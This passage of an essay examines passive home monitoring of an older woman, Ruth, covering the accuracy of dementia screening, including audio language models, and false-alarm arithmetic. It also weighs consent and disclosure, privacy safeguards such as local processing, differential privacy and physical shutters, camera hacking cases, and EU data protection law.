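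Their model had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.87, meaning it would score a randomly chosen impaired person higher than a randomly chosen unimpaired person 87% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The AUC fell to 0.79 when the model used only the first five minutes of each recording. The team appears to have chosen the model's 29 features using all 200 people before cross-validating it, which would inflate the result.

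Audio language models, which can take in sound as well as text, may not need training to detect cognitive impairment from speech. Shahin, Ahmed and Epps (2025), in *Zero-Shot Cognitive Impairment Detection from Speech Using AudioLLM*, asked one such model, Qwen2-Audio, to judge recordings of people describing pictures for a clinician. With the best wording of the question, its accuracy averaged across the impaired and unimpaired groups was 57.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Shahin and colleagues call this comparable to models trained for the task, which is true mainly because those models also did poorly, scoring between 46 and 59% on part of the same collection.

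*Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reported better results from eight newer models, also using picture descriptions. On one collection of recordings, the models' direct answers had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.84, while a simple classifier trained on their internal activity had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.97. The models evidently extracted much more information from the speech than they used in their answers.

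Zhao and colleagues tried to distinguish healthy people from people with dementia, and left those with mild impairment out of the main comparison. They also warn that software can learn shortcuts from such recordings. Interviewers prompted impaired speakers more often, so a model could have scored well by detecting the prompts. The team removed the interviewers' speech from this collection, but differences in recording quality could also reveal which group a speaker belonged to. A smart speaker at home might similarly learn to detect relatives finishing an older person's sentences, rather than impairment in that person's own speech.

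### How many flags are right?

Suppose a company screens 1,000 people for mild cognitive impairment and 150 of them have it. That rate of 15% is within the 6 to 20% range Moon and colleagues give for people aged 60 to 89. Suppose also that the software performs as well as the average in the meta-analysis and each person gets one result.

1. The software flags 84% of the 150 impaired people, or 126, and misses 24.
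2. It wrongly flags 15% of the 850 unimpaired people, or about 128.
3. It therefore flags about 254 people, of whom 126 are impaired.

The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition, is 126 divided by 254, or about 50%. In general, for a sensitivity *s*, a specificity *c* and a share *p* of people with the condition,

positive predictive value = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)).

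The rarer the condition, the more of the flags are wrong, even if the software doesn't change.

| Share of people impaired | Found | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 50 | 10 | 141 | 26% |
| 15% | 126 | 24 | 128 | 50% |
| 20% | 168 | 32 | 120 | 58% |

The share of flags that are right also depends heavily on the specificity. At 80%, the lower end of the confidence interval, the software would wrongly flag 170 of the 850 unimpaired people, and 43% of its flags would be right. At 89% specificity, 57% would be right.

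A company can change how many people its software flags by moving the threshold. Wilson and Jungner illustrate this with a blood test for anaemia in 100 people, 20 of whom have it. With a strict threshold, the test finds 15 of the 20 and wrongly flags 2 others. With a looser one, it finds 19 but wrongly flags 10.

*Multimodal neuroimaging and AI integration in cognitive disorders*, a review, cites a study by Obuchi and colleagues in which motion sensors detected cognitive impairment with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 64%. Among the same 1,000 people, such a test would find 144 of the 150 with cognitive impairment and wrongly flag about 300 others, so only about a third of its flags would be right. A company could truthfully advertise the 96% alone, but customers wouldn't know from that how often a flag was wrong.

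The chance that a flag is right also depends on why somebody is using the device. If Clare bought it because her mother had twice got lost on the way home, the chance that Ruth was impaired might have been 40% before any flag. With the average figures from the meta-analysis, a flag would be right about 79% of the time. If the same software came switched on in every router, most of the people it screened would have given nobody any reason to worry, and a much larger share of its flags would be false.

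### A small error repeated every day

These figures are based on one result per person, but home monitoring can check people every day. Suppose software checks Ruth's routine each night and wrongly reports a worrying change on 1% of the days when she is well. Over a year of good health, she would get an average of 3.65 false alarms (365 × 0.01). A company with 1,000 healthy customers would send about ten a day.

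If each day's error were independent of the others, Ruth's chance of having at least one false alarm in the year would be 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97%. But errors would probably cluster. A grandson who stays for a week could cause several, while another customer might have none all year. The average would still be between three and four.

The company could wait for three worrying days in a row before alerting anyone. If errors were independent, this would almost eliminate false alarms, since the chance of being wrong on all three of any given days would be one in a million. But it wouldn't help much with the grandson's visit. It would also delay a true alert by two days, which hardly matters for dementia but could matter a lot for an infection.

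### The wish not to know

Ruth might reasonably prefer a few years without worry to knowing that she is likely to develop dementia, especially if no treatment would change the outcome. Benjamin Bensadon, a specialist in geriatric medicine quoted by Advisory Board, warned that a positive result can make someone wary about her memory for the rest of her life. A false positive could cause the same worry, and every forgotten name might seem to confirm the result.

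A person can avoid a clinic test by not booking one, but she can refuse a finding from passive screening only if she knows she is being screened. Depp, Holden and Granholm, in *Digital Measurement of Subjective Experiences in Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias (AD/ADRD)*, recommend that researchers ask participants whether they want their own results. A company should also ask everyone this before screening begins. If it asked Ruth whether she wanted to hear about her memory only after the software had flagged her, the question would reveal that it had found something.

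If Ruth says no, the company could still tell Clare the results, but Clare would have trouble keeping them from her mother. Clare might start checking the stove or correcting small mistakes, and Ruth would soon guess. The safest way to respect Ruth's wish is not to run the analysis. Ruth could still have fall alerts, because she can want help after a fall without wanting a forecast of her mental decline.

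Many people do want to know if they are showing early signs of dementia. Hackett, Wurtz and colleagues (2025), in *Older Adults’ Views of Smartphone-Based Monitoring for Dementia Risk*, interviewed 17 cognitively normal people with an average age of 77. Interest in early detection made monitoring more acceptable, and 76% said they were likely to join a future study of it. Others doubted that it would be clinically useful, or pointed out that a change in their behaviour might have another cause. All 17 came from an Alzheimer's research centre, and people who would rather not know are probably less likely to join one.

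The wish not to know has less force when other people are in danger. If Ruth still drives and has begun to miss red lights, she can't reasonably ask everyone to keep quiet about it. But the missed lights are a better reason to talk to her than a score from her speaker, which might be wrong.

### Who hears first, and who has to act

If the software flags a possible memory problem, Ruth should normally be the first to hear. The finding is about her, and she may be able to explain it, for example by a new sleeping pill or a bad cold. In a case invented by Simon and colleagues, the speaker alerts Janice's daughter, so Janice may learn of the suspicion only when she has to defend herself against it. Clare should hear first only if Ruth chooses that. An emergency is different, because someone on the floor may be unable to answer.

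It is harder to decide what should happen after the software flags someone. Wilson and Jungner cite earlier work warning that a search for cases will fall into disrepute unless it provides for diagnosis, follow-up and treatment. If a company tells Clare that her mother's speech has changed, it leaves her worried and having to find a doctor herself. The doctor may know nothing about the software, and half of the patients who come because of it may be well. Depp and colleagues list urgent responses and the burden on health-care staff among the obstacles to using passive sensing in care.

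Follow-up tests can remove many of the false alarms, but they also produce errors. For example, a doctor might give all 254 flagged people the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short cognitive test. Moon and colleagues report a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 84% at one cut-off. If those figures hold for mild impairment, and the test's errors are unrelated to the software's, 77 impaired and about 20 unimpaired people would test positive again. Nearly four in five of these positive results would be correct. But 49 people whom the software had correctly flagged would test negative and be falsely reassured.

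Whoever switches on the screening should therefore arrange the follow-up first, including who contacts the person, how soon, and who takes over if nobody answers. In SINEW, research staff check an alert about a lack of movement and then contact the participant. A family has no such team, so if the alert goes only to Clare's phone and she is asleep or on a plane, Ruth may be relying on help that isn't coming.

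The absence of an alert can also mislead. The software in the example missed 24 impaired people, whose families might assume that all was well. If Ruth tells Clare that she has been getting muddled, Clare should not answer that the app hasn't sent an alert.

### Errors that fall unevenly

Screening can be much less accurate for some groups than it is on average. Shahin and colleagues' best-performing question was 60.9% accurate for Mandarin speakers and 54.6% for English speakers, possibly because the model's training data included a lot of Mandarin. In Cohn and colleagues' study, women tended to speak faster than men with similar test scores, so a single threshold for slow speech would wrongly flag more men and miss more women.

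Disability could cause larger errors. A man who stammers may pause often, and someone speaking a second language may search for words, though neither has a memory problem. A stroke can slow speech or walking without affecting memory. The studies that Matias and colleagues reviewed often required participants to walk and manage daily activities independently, and commonly excluded people with major health problems such as a stroke. SINEW also excludes people whose stroke or Parkinson's disease limits basic activities. The results may therefore not apply to some of the people families most want to monitor.

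Suppose the specificity were 65% instead of 85% for people with a particular disability. Among 1,000 of them, 150 of whom had mild impairment, the software would wrongly flag about 298, and only 30% of the flags would be right. A company that published only an average for all its customers would hide this lower accuracy.

Comparing people with their own past behaviour would help somebody who has always spoken slowly, but it would help less with a new or worsening disability, because the software might misclassify the effects of a painful hip as a change in the brain. Depp and colleagues add that wearables may not be calibrated for the thinner skin of older people, so the readings may be wrong. Matias and colleagues found no study that examined whether passive sensing works equally well for people of different cultures, incomes or access to technology.

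### "Earlier detection costs nothing and can only help"

The claim is most plausible when the sensor is already in the house. Adding another calculation to data from Ruth's watch might cost the company almost nothing. But in the example, finding 126 impaired people meant flagging 254, and all 254 would need an appointment. Wilson and Jungner expected screening to raise a community's total medical costs, because it finds more people who need treatment, many of them elderly and likely to need care for a long time. Patients, their families and the health service would bear costs that the company didn't.

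There are good reasons to find problems early. Wilson and Jungner support screening for phenylketonuria, a rare inherited disease, because it does very serious harm unless doctors find and treat it very early in life. A change in Ruth's sleep or speech might also come from something treatable, such as an infection or a side effect of medicine. Moon and colleagues argue that early physical, social and behavioural programmes can delay or even reverse cognitive decline. They cite, among other studies, a two-year randomised trial of diet, exercise, cognitive training and vascular risk monitoring in older people at risk of decline.

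Ding and colleagues mention the American approval of lecanemab, a new drug that aims to slow Alzheimer's disease itself rather than just relieve its symptoms. The task force's 2020 statement came before that approval, so it can't settle whether early detection is worthwhile now. But a treatment that helps patients diagnosed in a clinic may not help people flagged by a smart speaker, some of whom don't have Alzheimer's disease.

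Early knowledge can be useful even without a treatment. Matias and colleagues note that it can help people understand what lies ahead, say what care they want and organise their money. While she is still able to, Ruth could choose who should make decisions for her later. These are good reasons to offer her a test. It is less certain whether screening helps people plan, and the task force called for research on this. Ruth could also make most of these plans at 79 without a computer's warning that she might be ill.

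Earlier detection can also seem to help when it has changed nothing. Suppose Ruth would have been diagnosed at 82 and moved into care at 86. If a sensor leads to a diagnosis at 79 and she still moves at 86, she will have spent seven years at home after her diagnosis instead of four. A company could present the extra three years as a benefit, though the sensor did not delay her move. Wilson and Jungner describe a real example. In at least one survey, patients whose lung cancer was found early by mass X-rays survived little better, if at all, than those who went to a doctor with symptoms.

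Only trials that compare screened people with similar unscreened people can show whether home screening helps. Wilson and Jungner warn that once doctors generally believe in early treatment, withholding it for a trial seems unethical, so the belief may never be properly tested. Companies could create the same problem by adding memory screening to millions of smart speakers before anyone knows whether it helps.

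## Design safeguards and what each one stops

Engineers can limit what a monitoring system collects, where it analyses the data, how long it keeps the data and who sees the results. Each measure covers only one of these steps, so one that keeps strangers out may not stop a relative who has the password. Some measures also make monitoring less effective, which matters if a resident agreed to it in case she falls.

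### Coarser sensors and the fall they may miss

The simplest safeguard is a sensor that can't record much. An infrared motion detector never takes a picture, so nobody can steal one from it. Engineers can also build this kind of limit into a more capable device. *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (Do, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a microphone called PrivacyMic, whose circuits let through only sounds that people can't hear. Speech never reaches the processor, so no software update could start recording it.

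Even a coarse sensor allows inferences about routine, and people often misjudge what it can do. *Remote Passive Sensing of Older Adults' Activities and Function*, by Miller, Kaye and colleagues, draws on five American studies of older people and their carers, and reports that users may worry that a motion detector in the bathroom can see or hear them. One exhausted carer disliked the idea of the researchers noticing that she was lying in bed. Miller and colleagues treat this as a case of too little trust, but her concern was reasonable because the study had put a sensor mat under the mattress.

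Other participants expected more from the technology than it could do. One man hoped the sensors would alert him if his wife, who had Alzheimer's disease, sleepwalked out of the front door. A woman was disappointed that her husband's watch couldn't locate him on long bicycle rides. The consent forms stated that the technology "will not detect a break-in, a fall, or other emergencies", but some families still needed a reminder later.

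A motion detector can easily miss a fall. If someone falls and lies still, the detector registers no movement, just as it would if she were reading or had gone out. Miller and colleagues found that a long spell on the couch could produce the same readings as an empty room. In a shared home, a husband walking about upstairs could hide his wife's fall in the kitchen.

Software can send an alert after a period without movement, but somebody has to choose the period. With SINEW's limit of 24 hours, Ruth could spend a night and most of the next day on the floor. With a limit of two hours, Clare might get an alert whenever her mother watched a long film.

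Radar or a depth camera could detect the fall itself, but it would have to measure Ruth's body in more detail, even if it showed her only as a silhouette. The alternative is to accept a detailed sensor and restrict what happens to its readings.

### Local processing

With local processing, the device or a hub in the home does the analysis, so the raw signals don't have to leave the home. A radar unit in Ruth's bathroom could check her movements for signs of a fall, delete the readings and send the company only the words "possible fall". The company's employees then couldn't look at the readings, an insurer couldn't buy them from the company, and a thief who broke into its servers wouldn't find them.

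Processing data in the home keeps it from the company, but doesn't limit what relatives learn. Suppose a hub in Ruth's hall cupboard combines data on her bathroom visits and sleep, sends nothing to any company, and alerts her daughter, Clare, that Ruth may have a urinary infection. Clare learns exactly what she would have learned if a distant server had done the calculation. In terms of contextual integrity, the subject, the recipient and the type of information are all the same.

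Local processing keeps the data from the company, and in many homes that may be all anyone wants. But families can't always sort out the rest themselves. Ruth may not have agreed to let Clare know, and a controlling husband can read the results from a box in the hall as easily as from a website.

A better design would show Ruth the suspected infection first and let her decide whether to tell Clare. That wouldn't work for a fall, because she might be unable to answer.

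### Amazon's withdrawal of a local option

Until March 2025, some Echo owners could choose a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". The setting had the speaker process audio instead of sending it to Amazon's servers, according to The Star's *Amazon ends little-used privacy feature that let Echo users opt out* (2025). Amazon emailed the customers who used the setting to say it would end on 28 March.

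The Echo setting that prevented voice recording transfers had worked on only three models, for American customers who used English, according to UNB's *Amazon to end little-used echo privacy feature that prevented voice recording transfers*. Amazon said that fewer than 0.03% of customers used it. That figure is weak evidence that people didn't want the setting, because it may include the many Echo customers who never had the choice.

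BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* quotes Amazon as saying it was focusing on the privacy controls that customers use most and that work with generative AI, which relies on its servers. This is a plausible technical reason, since a small speaker can't run a large language model, but it doesn't help customers who bought the speaker because they could stop it from sending recordings to Amazon.

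Gülen (2025) reports in *Amazon just killed a vital Alexa privacy feature* that Amazon switched customers who did nothing to a different setting, "Don't save recordings". Audio that stayed in the house under the old setting now goes to Amazon, and customers rely on Amazon not to keep it.

A company that controls a safeguard through software can remove it from devices it has already sold, unless a law or contract prevents this. Do and colleagues suggest selling speakers without sensors and letting customers add microphones from other manufacturers, who could compete on privacy. Those manufacturers could also remove a safeguard, but they would have less to gain from the recordings.

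### Conclusions in place of recordings, and short retention

If a system sends only its conclusion, such as a message that Ruth fell on Tuesday, a leak would embarrass her less than a leaked video of the fall. But some conclusions, such as "may have memory problems", are more sensitive than the signals behind them, and mistakes are harder to challenge without those signals. In one of the studies that Miller and colleagues describe, nearly all participants found charts of their own routines easy to understand, but over half doubted the sensors' accuracy on at least one routine. Seeing two sensors agree reassured them.

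If the hub deletes everything except its conclusion, Ruth can't check the readings behind it. The hub could instead keep them at home for a few days for her to review, and send only the conclusion to anyone else.

Short retention mainly protects people against later uses. If the company deletes Ruth's sleep records after a month, nobody can run new dementia software on them in 2030, and a hacker or a court can obtain only the latest month. Deletion doesn't undo a conclusion Clare has already received. It also conflicts with any feature that compares Ruth with her own past, which may need months of data. The company could keep a nightly count of bathroom visits and delete the detailed readings, though the count is also revealing.

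A company may keep data for longer than its app displays it. Comcast's customers can see seven days of motion events, but that alone doesn't show that Comcast deletes older ones.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy adds random errors to data so that the output would look much the same whatever any one record contained. Suppose a company wants to know how many of its 1,000 customers were up after midnight. Each customer's hub has a 75% chance of giving the true answer and otherwise gives the opposite one. A customer whose hub answers "yes" may well have been asleep.

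The company can still estimate the total. If 300 people were really up, it can expect about 225 "yes" answers from them and 175 from the other 700, or 400 in all. Because it knows the error rate, it can work backwards: (400 − 250) / 0.5 = 300.

Formally, a method *M* is differentially private if, for any two inputs *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set of outputs *E*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *E*] + δ.

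The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any output, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. In the example, "yes" is three times as likely when Ruth was up as when she was asleep, so e^ε is 3, ε is about 1.1 and δ is zero.

The protection weakens with repetition. If Ruth gets up every night, her hub will send a "yes" on about 22 or 23 nights out of 30. If she never gets up, it will send one on about seven or eight. After a month the company could easily tell the difference. Engineers therefore treat ε as a budget, and each new answer uses up some of it.

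Differential privacy works much better for statistics about many people than for alerts about one person. An alert about Ruth has to depend on Ruth's own data, and Clare would soon ignore a fall detector that was wrong a quarter of the time.

### Adding noise to Wi-Fi signals

Some Wi-Fi sensing systems compute features from the signal and send them to a company, and software then uses them to recognise activities. In *Differentially Private Feature Release for Wireless Sensing*, Yilmaz, Aksoy and colleagues (2025) tried to keep such features useful while hiding who was in the room and where they were.

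One safeguard converts channel state information into spectrograms, which show how strongly a signal fluctuates at each frequency over time. It caps the size of each spectrogram so that no recording can stand out too much, then adds random noise, with less noise in the parts that matter most for recognising the activity. The main test used 11,286 three-second recordings of six people doing nine activities, with up to five people in the room at once. The tests of joints and breathing used other recordings.

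| What software tried to infer | Without noise | With noise (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | 89.7% correct | 86.3% correct |
| Which of six people | 82.5% correct | 35.8% correct |
| Which of five locations | 71.2% correct | 38.9% correct |
| Position of the joints | 58.4 mm average error | 65.6 mm average error |
| Breaths per minute | 0.92 average error | 1.18 average error |

Making people so much harder to identify is worth the modest loss of 3.4 percentage points in activity recognition accuracy. The loss was larger, from 86.4 to 81.3, on a score that gives all nine activities equal weight. With stronger noise (ε = 0.5), the software recognised 83.5% of activities and identified people 27.1% of the time. Spreading the noise evenly was worse for both usefulness and privacy.

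The results provide little evidence about safety monitoring, because none of the nine activities was a fall. Identification also remained more than twice as accurate as guessing, which would be right 16.7% of the time. Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that the varying noise could itself leak information, because its pattern depends on the private data.

A bigger difficulty is that the guarantee covers one short recording, while home monitoring is continuous. A day contains 28,800 three-second periods. Under the simplest rule, the budgets add up, so 20 recordings at ε = 1 could use a total of up to ε = 20. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but it still grows. Yilmaz and colleagues suggest that a device could stop sending, add more noise or send less often once it has used up its budget. But Ruth needs her fall detector to work all year, so it could hardly stop when its budget ran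 out.

*Controlling Activity Leakage in Wi-Fi CSI Feedback* (Seif, Kludze and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different threat, a stranger who intercepts beamforming feedback. This feedback consists of the unencrypted reports that the Karlsruhe team used to recognise people. The reports give the router's aim as a set of angles, and devices normally round each angle to the nearest of several fixed values. The paper's method makes the rounding partly random, so the device sometimes reports a neighbouring value.

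This safeguard, which randomises some of the angles a device reports to the router, was tested only in simulation. Over 1,000 trials, an eavesdropper tried to work out whether a person was stationary, walking, jogging or running. When the device only rounded the angles as usual, the eavesdropper was wrong 19% of the time. When it randomised 30% of them, the error rate passed 50%, compared with 75% for guessing. Randomising also weakened the connection, reducing average signal power from 98.7% of what perfect aim would give to somewhat above 75%. The router receives the same altered reports, so a motion-sensing service that relied on them would probably become less accurate too.

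Seif and colleagues also calculate how privacy loss builds up if a device sends 10,000 reports in ten seconds. They call the total "well controlled" because it grows with the square root of the number of reports, but that still multiplies the loss by 100, so a budget of 0.1 per report would grow to about 10. At that level, one output could be about 22,000 times as likely under one input as under another, which is a very weak guarantee. The simulated attack is better evidence that the method helps, though it covers only one way of eavesdropping.

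Neither technique would keep anything from Clare if her app still received accurate conclusions about her mother.

### Shutters, switches and physical intuition

Many people cover their laptop's camera with tape even though it has a light to show when it is on. Do and colleagues point out that attackers have suppressed such lights. People also distrust the mute buttons on smart speakers, sometimes even when the button does stop the microphone. Some unplug the speaker instead, then have to wait for it to restart.

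Do and colleagues propose controls that people can understand from everyday experience of the physical world, as they understand that an opaque cover blocks a camera's view. They recommend that users change a sensor's state by hand and be able to perceive whether it can capture anything. They also recommend that the sensor turn on only through a deliberate act and turn off when the user has finished. They illustrate these recommendations with three prototypes.

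| Prototype | How it turns on | How it turns off | People in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Webcam Cover | The user presses a button and a film over the lens turns clear | The film turns opaque when the camera's own light goes out | 20 |
| Candid Mic | The user opens a hinged case, which connects the microphone to light-powered cells | The user closes the case, which visibly breaks the connection | 16 |
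| On-demand RFID, a radio tag like those in door fobs | The user presses a well of red liquid, which completes the antenna | The user lets go and the liquid runs back | 17 |

In each test, participants trusted the prototype more than the ordinary products they compared it with, such as a manual webcam cover or a commercial smart speaker. Webcam users liked not having to remember to put the cover back. Participants trusted Candid Mic because they could see that it had no power.

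Trust here means confidence that a control works as expected, and that confidence can be mistaken. The tests were small, and Do and some of the same colleagues had built the prototypes. The webcam test recruited people who already used covers, and the microphone test recruited people worried about secret recording, so the results may not apply to people who have never thought about being recorded.

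A dishonest manufacturer could also exploit this kind of trust. Do and colleagues give the example of a hidden component that stores enough electricity to keep Candid Mic running after its case closes. They call this "privacy theater". A buyer who can't take the device apart needs someone independent to check it.

Physical controls work best for cameras, because people understand what blocks a view. Sound passes through doors, and Ruth can't put tape over a router's radio signals. Do and colleagues designed their controls to stop remote attackers, not people who can touch the device. If Clare visits and opens the shutter, Ruth loses its protection even though the shutter is working as designed.

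### Signs that sensing is on

Lights, chimes and notices can tell people that a sensor is active, but they conflict with many designers' aim of making sensors easy to ignore. Miller and colleagues recommend small sensors in neutral colours, without lights or beeps, so that participants can keep to their usual routines. That may suit Ruth, who knows where the sensors are, but a visiting plumber would not know they were there. A notice by the front door would tell him without putting a blinking light in her bedroom.

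People may notice a sign without understanding it. One participant in the studies Miller and colleagues describe was puzzled by "mysterious numbers" on a wall sensor. Even a clear light shows a visitor only that the sensor is on, not what the software infers or who receives the result.

Do and colleagues describe a speaker, designed by Ahmad and colleagues, whose microphone cable visibly disconnects when someone mutes it. Visitors can see at a glance whether it is muted, but somebody still has to mute it for them. In another study they cite, device owners tended to treat visitors' privacy as secondary. Guests could have their own controls, though this might cause friction with the host.

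### Permissions, pauses and deletion

With separate permissions for each recipient, Ruth could send fall alerts to Clare and her walking speed to her doctor, and keep her kitchen log to herself. A single "sharing" switch would force her to treat all three alike. Separate permissions would suit the speaker users whom Cuadra and colleagues interviewed, but a screen with twenty switches might not. Permissions can't stop Clare from forwarding an alert to her brother-in-law, and they protect Ruth only if Clare can't change them without her.

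A pause button gives the monitored person some control but can leave a safety monitor off when it is needed. If Ruth pauses the bathroom radar before a bath, forgets to restart it, and slips that night, no alert goes out. The controls that Do and colleagues recommend would make this worse, since they keep sensors off unless somebody is deliberately using them. That rule suits a microphone that takes requests, but a fall detector that worked only when Ruth switched it on would be no better than an emergency button.

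People can already pause a wearable's monitoring by taking it off. In one of the studies Miller and colleagues describe, participants agreed to wear a watch day and night, except when bathing. The overall rate of daily wear was 86.5%, but after about five months the rate at night was only 69.5%. Participants had expected to be comfortable sleeping in the watch but weren't. The watch recorded steps and sleep, but a fall detector worn the same way would have been off their wrists in the bath and on roughly three nights in ten.

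Designers can reduce the conflict by making a pause end automatically after an hour, or by letting Ruth pause the microphone while the fall detector stays on. The system could also notify Clare of every pause, but then Ruth would have to explain why she wanted privacy, and might stop using the button. Instead, it could notify Clare only if a pause outlasted a limit that Ruth had chosen. If Ruth understands the danger and wants no limit, she is entitled to take that risk.

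Someone with dementia may need a simpler control, and renewing consent can't depend on whether they can find a menu. One carer told Miller and colleagues that his relative pulled the sensors off the wall and put them in her pocket. He thought he should have mounted them higher. That would have kept the data coming, but it would also have taken away her only way to stop the monitoring.

Ruth should also be able to delete her data without asking Clare. But deleted files can leave traces, and Do and colleagues note that destroying the hardware is more certain. Ruth could destroy the hub in her cupboard, but not a company's servers or the copy on her daughter's phone.

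### Passwords, updates and a breach of home cameras

All these controls depend on keeping strangers out of the device. In late 2025, South Korean police arrested four people accused of hacking more than 120,000 internet-connected cameras in homes and businesses. According to ThaiCERT's *South Korea Arrests Suspects for Hacking Over 120,000 IP Cameras* (2025), they allegedly took live footage and recordings.

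The suspects reportedly worked independently. TechCentral.ie (2025) reports that police accuse one of hacking 63,000 cameras and producing 545 videos, and another of hacking around 70,000 and producing 648. Both allegedly sold the videos as sexual material. The Korean news site fnnews reports that investigators found no evidence that the other two suspects distributed any. The hacked cameras had simple passwords, such as repeated characters or sequences of numbers. Eye Radio's *South Korea* notes that people often buy these cameras to keep children and pets safe.

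A strong password would have blocked the method that police described. A closed shutter would have hidden the room even from someone who had the password. A short retention period would have left fewer recordings to steal, but the hackers could still have watched live. Local processing would not have helped by itself, because the hackers got into the cameras in people's homes and did not need a company's server. This is another reason to doubt that keeping processing in the home solves the privacy problem.

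Good passwords don't protect against faults in the software. Pravda's *Hekeri si mohli pozerať videá zo spální aj detských izieb* (2026), a Slovak news report, describes five vulnerabilities affecting about 1.1 million cameras. *가정용 홈캠, 사생활 유출 취약점 확인* (홍, November 2026) reports flaws in ten home camera products, some of which could let an outsider watch the footage. These reports show that break-ins were possible, but not that they happened in all those homes.

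Owners usually need an update to fix such faults. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Watch out — TP-Link Tapo Camera vulnerabilities could let hackers spy inside homes*, urged owners of a popular TP-Link camera to install the update after researchers found two flaws in it. A household that has read about Amazon's withdrawn setting may be wary of updates, but refusing them all would leave known flaws unfixed.

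### Which safeguards would protect Ruth

The table shows which harms each safeguard could prevent in Ruth's home. "Partly" means that the safeguard reduces the harm or works only in some cases. The last column shows whether the safeguard could also prevent help from reaching her after a fall.

| Safeguard | A stranger sees or hears Ruth | The company reuses her data | Clare learns more than Ruth wants | The carer is unaware of the sensing | Could a fall go unnoticed? |
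|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser sensor | Prevents | Partly | Partly | No help | Yes |
| Local processing | Partly | Mostly prevents | No help | No help | Unlikely |
| Conclusions only | Partly | Partly | Partly | No help | Unlikely |
| Differential privacy | Partly | Partly | No help | No help | Yes, if alerts use the noisy data |
| Short retention | Partly: not live viewing | Prevents after deletion | Partly: past events only | No help | No |
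| Shutter or power switch | Prevents while off | Partly: no new data while off | Prevents while off | Partly, if she can see it | Yes |
| Light or notice | No help | No help | No help | Partly | No |
| Permission for each recipient | No help | Partly | Prevents, if Ruth controls it | No help | Yes, if nobody suitable gets the alert |
| Pause and deletion | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly, if she knows about it | Yes, while paused |
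| Strong password and updates | Mostly prevents | No help | No help | No help | No |

Suppose Ruth wants help if she falls in the bathroom but doesn't want Clare to know how often she goes there. A motion detector could miss the fall, and a camera would show too much. A radar unit with local processing would suit her better, if it had proved reliable at detecting falls. When it detected one, it could ask aloud whether she was all right and send Clare "possible fall" if she didn't answer within a minute. The hub could keep the readings for a day so that Ruth could look into a false alarm, without sending anyone a count of her visits.

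Ruth could pause the radar for an hour when her grandson has his bath on Saturday, and it would restart automatically. A notice by the door would tell the carer about the sensors, and Ruth could mute the speaker's microphone while the carer phoned her lawyer. The router's motion sensing could stay off, since it would add little to Ruth's safety and would record everyone's movements.

Under this arrangement, the watch may still send Ruth's sleep records to its manufacturer. If the manufacturer offers neither local processing nor prompt deletion, she can stop wearing it at night. Clare would need to set strong passwords and install updates, but the person who does this usually also controls the permissions. Ruth should therefore have her own login, and the hub should announce any change to the settings aloud. Otherwise Clare could log in from another town and turn on the count of bathroom visits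 without her mother knowing.

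## Law and oversight

Most of the safeguards in Ruth's home work only as long as a company keeps offering them. A law could require companies to do so, but neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law on home monitoring. Both rely on broader laws about data, medical products, recording and police searches. Ruth has a Comcast router, so she lives in the United States, but some of the examples move her household to Europe because European law deals with some of the questions more fully.

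### Who is responsible inside a home?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the handling of information about identifiable people. It exempts individuals engaged in a "purely personal or household activity", so a family can keep an address book or film a birthday without issuing a privacy notice.

The leading case on this exception is *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. Ryneš fixed a camera under the eaves of his house in the Czech Republic after several attacks on his family and home. It recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. Only he had access to the footage, which the system overwrote when the disk was full. In October 2007 somebody broke a window with a catapult, and the footage helped identify two suspects. One of them asked the data protection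 office whether the camera was lawful. The office found that Ryneš had broken the law by recording passers-by without their consent, not informing them and not reporting the system.

The court held that the exception didn't cover Ryneš. It emphasized the word "purely", reasoning that a camera covering even part of a public space points outwards from the home. The court was interpreting the directive that the GDPR later replaced, but the GDPR kept the exception's wording, and Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 11 December 2014, C-212/13, Ryneš*, a lawyer's note, applies the ruling to the GDPR. Losing the exception does not make a camera illegal, and the court added that the authorities could take account of Ryneš's legitimate interest in protecting his family and property. In *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), an English county court applied data protection law to a man's Ring cameras and doorbell,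 objecting especially to their microphones, which could pick up conversations well beyond his property.

If Ruth runs a bed mat for her own use, the exception clearly covers her. Whether it covers Clare is less clear, because the court limited it to the household setting of the person who processes the data, and Clare lives in another town. But looking after a parent is a personal activity by ordinary standards, so a court would probably hesitate to treat Clare like a business. A router that senses movement through a shared wall is closer to Ryneš's camera, although a neighbour's flat is not a public space.

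The household exception does not cover the company. Under the GDPR's preamble, the regulation applies to businesses that provide the means for household processing. A company that stores Ruth's sleep log must therefore have a legal ground for keeping it, explain what it collects, and delete what it no longer needs. Ruth could demand a copy of her records even though she has no login, but the company may not know she exists because only Clare's name is on the account.

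The United States has no general federal privacy law. About twenty states have passed their own, and these regulate businesses, so they don't need an exception for families.

### Is an inference about health protected as health data?

Under the GDPR, health data belong to a special category that a company can use only with explicit consent or on another ground from a short list. Ruth's movements at night are not obviously health data, but software can infer an illness from them.

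In 2022 the CJEU ruled that publishing the name of a person's spouse or partner counted as processing sensitive data, because a reader could deduce the person's sexual orientation from it, although a name is not sensitive in itself. The case came from Lithuania, where the heads of publicly funded bodies had to name their spouse or partner in a declaration of interests, which an ethics commission published online.

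That decision concerned sexual orientation, but its reasoning extends to health. The GDPR protects data "revealing" political opinions and data "concerning" health. The court refused to read "concerning" as requiring a more direct link, partly because the GDPR's definition of health data covers data that "reveal" a person's health status. On this reasoning, a log of Ruth's bathroom visits is health data if it indirectly reveals an illness. Nissenbaum reached much the same conclusion from the theory of contextual integrity.

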